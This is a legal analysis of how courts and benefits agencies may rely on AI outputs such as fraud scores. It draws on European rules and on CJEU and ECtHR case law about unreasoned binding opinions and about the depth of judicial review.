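Italy's Law 132 of 2025 lets judges use AI but reserves to them decisions on how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess the facts and evidence, and what order to make. This rules out a judgment that software issues by itself. It is less clear whether a judge who accepts a model's assessment of the evidence without checking it has made the decision herself. Her signature makes the decision formally hers, but the rule would achieve very little if a signature were always enough. The rule also does not specify what should happen to a judgment that breaks it.

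*L'intelligenza artificiale e il lavoro del giudice* (De Robbio, 2026) counts AI-run research and databases among the risks to judges' independence. That makes sense, because a judge who makes every decision herself can still be steered by a tool that keeps showing her the same line of cases.

The Italian judicial council adopted recommendations on AI on 8 October 2025, and *IA e machina sapiens della giustizia* (Iannone, 2026) turns them into a practical guide for the courts. The council updated the recommendations on 22 July 2026, according to *Ia, banche dati giurisprudenziali, anonimizzazione e tutela del dato* (2026). Iannone wrote for a transitional period that she expected to end in August 2026, but the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules has extended it to December 2027.

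Portugal's judicial council, the Conselho Superior da Magistratura, warns in *Recomendações no uso de inteligência artificial* (2026) that people's private use of AI tools and the suppliers' reputation can create a false sense of security. The presidents of Germany's highest regional courts discuss automation bias, hallucinations and the constitutional rule that only judges may exercise judicial power in *Grundlagenpapier KI 2026* (2026).

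The main European text is the set of guidelines on generative AI in the justice system that the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) issued in 2025. They emphasise legal certainty and judicial independence under human supervision, and they call for transparent reasons and a cautious, proportionate introduction of AI. They also cover the state's liability for damage, which most discussion about judges overlooks. The guidelines do not bind courts, but a party could cite them to show what a careful judge would have done.

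A separate Council of Europe group must report by 2027 on the Strasbourg court's use of new technology. Fikfak told it that AI should not decide whether an application is "manifestly ill-founded", because the decision involves a great deal of discretion and applicants cannot appeal it. She accepts uses such as digitising files and flagging missing information. She also advised the court to test how its lawyers and judges interact with such tools before introducing them.

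### The judge's own reasoning as a test

McNall took his standard from *Medpro Healthcare v HMRC* (2025), in which the Upper Tribunal held that a fair reading of the decision must show that the judge "brought their own independent judgment to bear". That standard could serve as a general test for automatic reliance. Under it, a judge could accept a system's output if her reasons showed why she trusted it and how it fitted with the other evidence.

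A judge could meet the test without repeating the system's work. A German judge can explain that an independent institute has tested the speed camera and that the driver has not pointed to any specific error. The Dutch judge could not have given a similar explanation for relying on ChatGPT's figure for the solar panels.

The test is hard to apply because it depends on the text of the decision, and language models are very good at writing text that sounds like independent judgment. Better evidence would include the judge's prompts, notes and changes to the draft, but the secrecy of deliberations will usually keep these from the parties. Unless the judge discloses her use of AI, the parties have to look for signs in the decision, such as an invented precedent, a fact that is not in the file or an important argument that she did not answer.

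Some mistakes leave no such sign. Suppose the judge hearing the benefits claimant's case asks a model to summarise a 600-page file, and the summary omits the tenancy agreement of the claimant's lodger. The judge then writes a thoughtful judgment against the claimant without the model's help. If the claimant's lawyer had relied on the agreement, its absence from the judgment would be obvious, and the claimant could complain that the judge had ignored a decisive argument. If the agreement was only an attachment nobody had mentioned, the judgment would look sound.

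## Why courts and agencies may face different tests

The judge who never saw the lodger's tenancy agreement and the official who stopped the payment made much the same mistake, but the same test may not suit both. The judge is independent and may make the final decision, while the official has thousands of files to process.

Three rulings on Hungarian cases help to distinguish the duties of courts from those of agencies. The rulings concern human opinions, not AI. Security officers concluded that a foreigner was dangerous but did not tell the immigration authority why. An official with an unexplained fraud score is in a similar position, because she receives a conclusion without the facts behind it.

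### Opinions that the authority could not examine

In July 2019, for example, the Hungarian immigration authority withdrew the refugee status of a man known as GM. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-159/21* (2022), two security bodies had concluded, without giving reasons, that his presence endangered national security, and Hungarian law obliged the authority to follow their conclusion. GM could ask for permission to see the secret material, but he could not have used it in any proceedings.

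On 22 September 2022 the Court of Justice held that the authority must have all the relevant information, assess it independently and give full reasons. Security services may contribute information, but the authority must be free to decide how much weight to give it and may not "confine itself to giving effect to a decision" by another body.

The second man, PQ, came to Hungary in 2005 as a professional footballer and lives there with his Hungarian partner and their two children (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-26/25*, 2026). In 2020 he applied for a settlement permit. A security service issued an opinion against him without giving reasons. The immigration authority had not seen the underlying information either, and it refused the permit. It later ordered him to leave and banned him from returning for ten years.

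The Court of Justice dealt with the permit in *NW and PQ* (2024) and with the expulsion in *Bukla* on 16 July 2026. Both times it held that the authority may not act solely on a binding opinion that gives no reasons. The authority must examine whether the decision is proportionate and whether the children depend on their father so much that they would have to leave the Union with him.

Under this arrangement, the security service had not shown that it considered PQ's family when it assessed him as dangerous. The immigration authority knew about the family but could not weigh their situation against the alleged danger, because nobody had described what that danger was.

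In *NW and PQ*, however, the Court of Justice of the European Union added that a state may make a security body's opinion binding if that body gives reasons and has considered all the relevant circumstances itself. EU law does not prescribe which authority must assess the circumstances and give reasons in residence cases, but in asylum cases such as GM's, the asylum authority must do so. One authority may therefore sometimes follow another, as long as one of them has examined the whole case and explained the result.

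Suppose the tax authority sends the benefits office a fraud score of 87 for a claimant, and a regulation requires the office to stop payments at 80 or above. The tax authority has not considered whether the man at the claimant's address is her lodger, and the benefits official does not know what produced the score. By analogy with the Hungarian cases, the office should not stop the payment. It would have a much better case for following the tax authority if investigators there had heard the claimant and written a report explaining why they did not believe her.

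### Why the judge's access is not enough

Hungary argued that letting judges read the classified file protected people enough. The Court of Justice rejected this in GM's case and again in *NW and PQ*, because people must be able to correct errors and add facts about themselves. For example, if a file recorded several calls to a suspected extremist, a judge might not know that the suspect was the family's plumber.

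States may still withhold details whose disclosure would directly endanger national security, for instance by putting someone's life at risk or revealing investigative methods. The Court of Justice of the European Union described how a court should handle such material:

1. The court considers whether security really prevents the authority from disclosing all its grounds and evidence.
2. If it does not, the authority gets a chance to disclose them. If the authority still refuses, the court may assess the decision only on the grounds and evidence that the person has seen.
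3. If security does prevent full disclosure, the court may take the secret evidence into account, but it must make sure that the person learns the substance of the grounds.
4. If nobody tells the person even that, the court must draw the appropriate conclusions.

Even without the power to declassify anything, a judge could disregard a score that a benefits office refused without good reason to disclose, and ask whether the remaining evidence justified stopping the payment. If that evidence consisted only of a shared address, the office would probably lose.

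Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, responded to *NW and PQ* in 2025 with a new safeguard. According to Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, the judge had to ask a public prosecutor to read the classified information and say whether the person was a danger. The prosecutor could not tell the person anything, and the judge did not have to give reasons for accepting or rejecting the prosecutor's view. Matevžič works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group that has litigated these cases.

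In *Bukla*, the Court of Justice held that the prosecutor's involvement was not enough. That involvement had given PQ a second conclusion that he could not answer. An authority would create much the same problem if it ran another model on a claimant's data and told the court only that both models agreed.

The duty to disclose has had mixed results. Matevžič reports that after the 2022 ruling, security agencies in several cases issued new opinions that the person was no longer a risk, and so avoided explaining the old ones. The old opinions may still have been right, since an agency might drop a sound case to protect an informant. In other cases, the agencies disclosed only a sentence naming the suspected offence. This hardly helps an innocent person, who still does not know what she is supposed to have done.

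### How far the comparison with a score goes

The right to answer still works well for the facts that a system uses. If the office tells the claimant that the system counted a second adult at her address, she can produce her lodger's tenancy agreement. The right works less well for the system's general method, which she could hardly dispute without an expert, as with the Dutch property valuations.

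The Hungarian officers presumably had reasons but kept them secret. Nobody can state the reasons for some machine-learning systems' output, so a court cannot solve the problem by ordering the authority to disclose them. A letter saying "your claim resembles past cases of fraud" would help the claimant about as little as the sentence naming an offence.

But the office can test a model on past claims, which is much harder to do with a security officer's judgment about one foreigner. Good test results are a reason to trust the model's score, and an unexplained human opinion has no such evidence behind it.

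A benefits office could also argue that the Hungarian rulings do not apply to it, because Hungarian law gave the immigration authority no choice, whereas a benefits official can usually reject a score. The claimant's best reply is that the freedom to disagree means little if the official has no basis for disagreeing, but the Court of Justice has not decided that point.

To rely on the Charter, the claimant would also have to show that EU law covers her benefit. Matevžič reports that the Hungarian authorities refused for years to apply each ruling to other kinds of immigration cases. However, a benefits office rarely has as good a reason for secrecy as a security service does.

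### The Charter's two sets of duties

Article 41 of the Charter covers the administrative stage. It requires the Union's institutions to handle people's affairs impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time, and to compensate people for damage they cause. It also gives people the right to see their file, subject to legitimate confidentiality and business secrets. The Hungarian cases concerned national authorities, so the Court of Justice relied on the general principle of sound administration instead of Article 41.

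Article 47 requires a court to be an independent and impartial tribunal established by law and to give a fair, public hearing within a reasonable time. People may have a lawyer, and those who cannot afford one must receive legal aid if they need it for effective access to justice. Article 41 does not require the same independence of officials, who may work for the ministry whose policy they apply.

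The right to respond also differs between authorities and courts. Before an authority decides, the person must be able to comment on the information it intends to use. In court, she must be able to examine and comment on everything that anyone submits to influence the judges. A benefits office could meet its duty before deciding by asking the claimant about the man at her address. If the office later gave the judge a validation report on its software, she would have to be allowed to examine and comment on that too.

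Reasons matter both when an agency makes a decision and when a court reviews it. The Court of Justice of the European Union explains that people need reasons to decide whether to sue, and that judges need them to review the decision. An agency that cannot explain a score therefore makes both its own work and the court's harder.

### When a court can repair the agency's mistake

The European Court of Human Rights does not require every agency to meet the standards of Article 6 of the Convention. An agency's procedure can fall short of them if the person can then go to a court that has full jurisdiction and meets those standards itself. In practice, full jurisdiction often means enough jurisdiction to deal with the dispute, and the court need not always decide the facts afresh.

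In *Bryan v. the United Kingdom* (1995), a council ordered a farmer in Cheshire to demolish two brick buildings he had built without planning permission. He said they were for agriculture. A planning inspector thought they looked more like detached houses, partly because they had Georgian-style windows and the doorways supposedly meant for calves did not reach the ground. The inspector did not appear independent, because he was a civil servant and the minister could take the case away from him at any time.

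The High Court could correct legal errors and irrational findings but could not replace the inspector's view of the facts with its own. The European Court of Human Rights still found unanimously that this review was enough, because the inspector had followed a fair procedure and, by the High Court hearing, the parties disagreed only about planning policy, where officials have wide discretion.

This reasoning has a weakness, because the lack of a factual dispute helped to justify the limited review but may also have resulted from it. Bryan's lawyers said he had dropped his challenge to the facts because the High Court's limited powers made it hopeless. The Strasbourg court replied that the High Court could at least have checked whether the inspector's findings were irrational.

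The Grand Chamber reached the opposite result in *Ramos Nunes de Carvalho e Sá v. Portugal* (2018). A disciplinary council had suspended a judge for 240 days, of which she served 100. She denied, among other things, calling an inspector a liar on the telephone. The council did not hear her or the witnesses at its sittings, and Portugal's Supreme Court refused a hearing because it could correct only obvious factual errors.

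The Grand Chamber found a violation of Article 6. It considered how serious the penalty was, how fair the council's procedure had been and what the parties disagreed about. Planning policy may require special expertise, but any court can decide whether someone used a particular word. Six of the 17 judges agreed that there was a violation only because one set of proceedings lacked an oral hearing. They feared that the majority was confusing reviewing a decision with remaking it, which would let courts take over the administration's work.

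A dispute over whether a man is a lodger or a partner is much closer to the Portuguese case than to the English one. The Strasbourg court accepts that judges can decide many technical benefits disputes on paper, but they may need a hearing to assess whether someone is telling the truth. The benefits office also cannot point to a fair procedure like the planning inspector's, since nobody opened the file.

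An earlier case, *Tsfayo v. the United Kingdom* (2006), did concern housing benefit. A review board refused to backdate a woman's benefit because it did not believe her explanation for claiming late. The board included councillors from the council that would have had to pay part of it. The High Court could not rehear the evidence, so it could not make up for the board's lack of independence. The Strasbourg court therefore found a violation.

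A court may also have the necessary powers and decline to use them. In *Chevrol v. France* (2003), a doctor with an Algerian diploma wanted to practise in France under a treaty. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, asked the foreign ministry whether Algeria was applying the treaty and treated the answer as binding, without assessing the doctor's evidence to the contrary. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the judges had let the ministry decide the central question.

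A tribunal would make the same mistake if it upheld the benefits decision simply because the system had flagged the claimant. The appeal is supposed to provide the examination that the office skipped, and if the tribunal does not test the flag either, nobody will have examined the claimant's case.

The tribunal could still treat the flag as evidence if independent test results showed how often such flags were right, and if the tribunal also considered the claimant's answer.

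This area is still developing. The European Court of Human Rights' case-law guide *Article 6 Civil* lists a Grand Chamber advisory opinion of 20 October 2026 on lawyers' disciplinary proceedings. The opinion covers, among other things, the lack of a remedy in which someone re-examines the facts and the law after hearing both sides.

### How agencies and courts differ

Countries organise their agencies and courts differently, but the main contrasts are roughly these:

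| | Agency | Court |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Many decisions, often with little time for each | Fewer cases and usually more time |
| Discretion | Often wide on policy, but narrow where a statute fixes who gets a benefit | Decides questions of law, but may defer on policy and sometimes on facts |
| Reasons | Must let the person understand and challenge the decision | Must also answer the arguments that could change the outcome |
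| Independence | May belong to the body that pays or enforces | Must be independent of both sides |
| Burden of proof | Usually needs evidence before it withdraws a benefit, and can collect more | Needs a rule about who loses if the evidence remains unclear |
| Further check | Often an internal review, then a tribunal or court | An appeal, often only on points of law, and none from the highest court |

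Some differences favour agencies and others favour courts. An official who doubts a flag can telephone the claimant or visit her flat, whereas a judge may have to work with the evidence the parties provide. But an agency, unlike a court, saves money when its official stops a payment.

A court can easily reverse the burden of proof by accident. If the office has to prove that the claimant lives with a partner, and the judge accepts the flag as sufficient proof, the claimant in effect has to prove that she does not. Much the same happened in the Post Office's prosecutions.

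### Should courts face the stricter test?

The case for stricter tests for courts rests largely on their full jurisdiction over officials' decisions. States can let officials use quick and imperfect procedures because a court can correct their mistakes afterwards. That justification fails if the court uses the same procedures. A mistake by the highest court is also harder to correct than one by an official, and lower courts may follow its reasoning in other cases.

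Courts may also face a different test because they must be independent of the parties. The benefits office is a party to any appeal against its decision, and it chose the AI system and perhaps the score at which payments stop. A judge who accepts the output without testing it lets that party settle the disputed fact, even if she is personally impartial.

Most people never reach a court, which limits how many agency errors courts can correct. Suppose an office stops 10,000 payments a year because an AI system flagged them, and 2,000 of those decisions are wrong. If 5% of the people wrongly affected appeal, even a court that never makes a mistake can help only 100 of them. Officials who open every file and notice a quarter of the errors would help 500.

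In general, if the agency's check catches a larger share of the errors than the share of affected people who appeal, it corrects more individual decisions than a court that decided every appeal correctly. At 15 minutes a file, checking all 10,000 would take 2,500 hours, which is less than two full-time officials work in a year. Investigating each claim thoroughly would take far longer, but a quick look at the file might reveal a tenancy agreement.

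The calculation slightly understates the courts' influence, because a single judgment can stop an authority from using a system at all, as the Dutch ruling on SyRI did. But people may wait years for such a judgment, and the authority may be able to avoid it. Matevžič describes an earlier Hungarian case in which the immigration office withdrew its decision after a judge had sent questions to the Court of Justice. The withdrawal ended the reference, and the office later adopted a similar decision.

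Agencies also act before a court reviews their decisions. A claimant whose benefits are stopped may lose her flat before she wins her case eight months later, and back payment will not return it. This is a good argument for requiring the agency to check the AI output before it stops the payment, even if the later court review is excellent.

### One test that depends on the stakes

A third possibility is to require the same degree of confidence in an output from courts and agencies, and to require more confidence from both when a mistake would do more harm or be harder to reverse. Some support for this comes from the cases. German judges justify the presumption for speed cameras partly on the ground that the fines are mild, and the Grand Chamber required closer review in the Portuguese case partly because the penalty was severe.

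Applying the same test to courts and agencies would avoid some odd results. If agencies faced a much more lenient test, an agency could lawfully stop a payment because of an AI flag that no court would accept as proof. Only claimants who appealed would win, although the evidence against the others was the same. If courts faced the more lenient test, they would uphold decisions that the agency should never have made.

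The stakes are difficult to judge. A €200 deduction may inconvenience one claimant and leave another unable to pay her rent, and the official may not know which effect it will have. An authority could also call each deduction minor even if its system wrongly took €200 from 50,000 people, or €10 million in total.

An official also cannot tell from the amount at stake whether anyone else will check the decision. If the office recovers an €80 overpayment because a well-tested system flagged it, tells the claimant why, and suspends recovery as soon as she objects, a later check may be enough. If the office stops her rent payment immediately, an official should look at the file first.

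Even if the same standard of confidence applied to both, the official and the judge would have different duties. The official can gather the missing evidence and should ask the claimant about the man at her address before acting. The judge must let both sides comment on the evidence, including any test results for the system, and decide whether that evidence supports the office's conclusion, without assuming that the flag settles the question.
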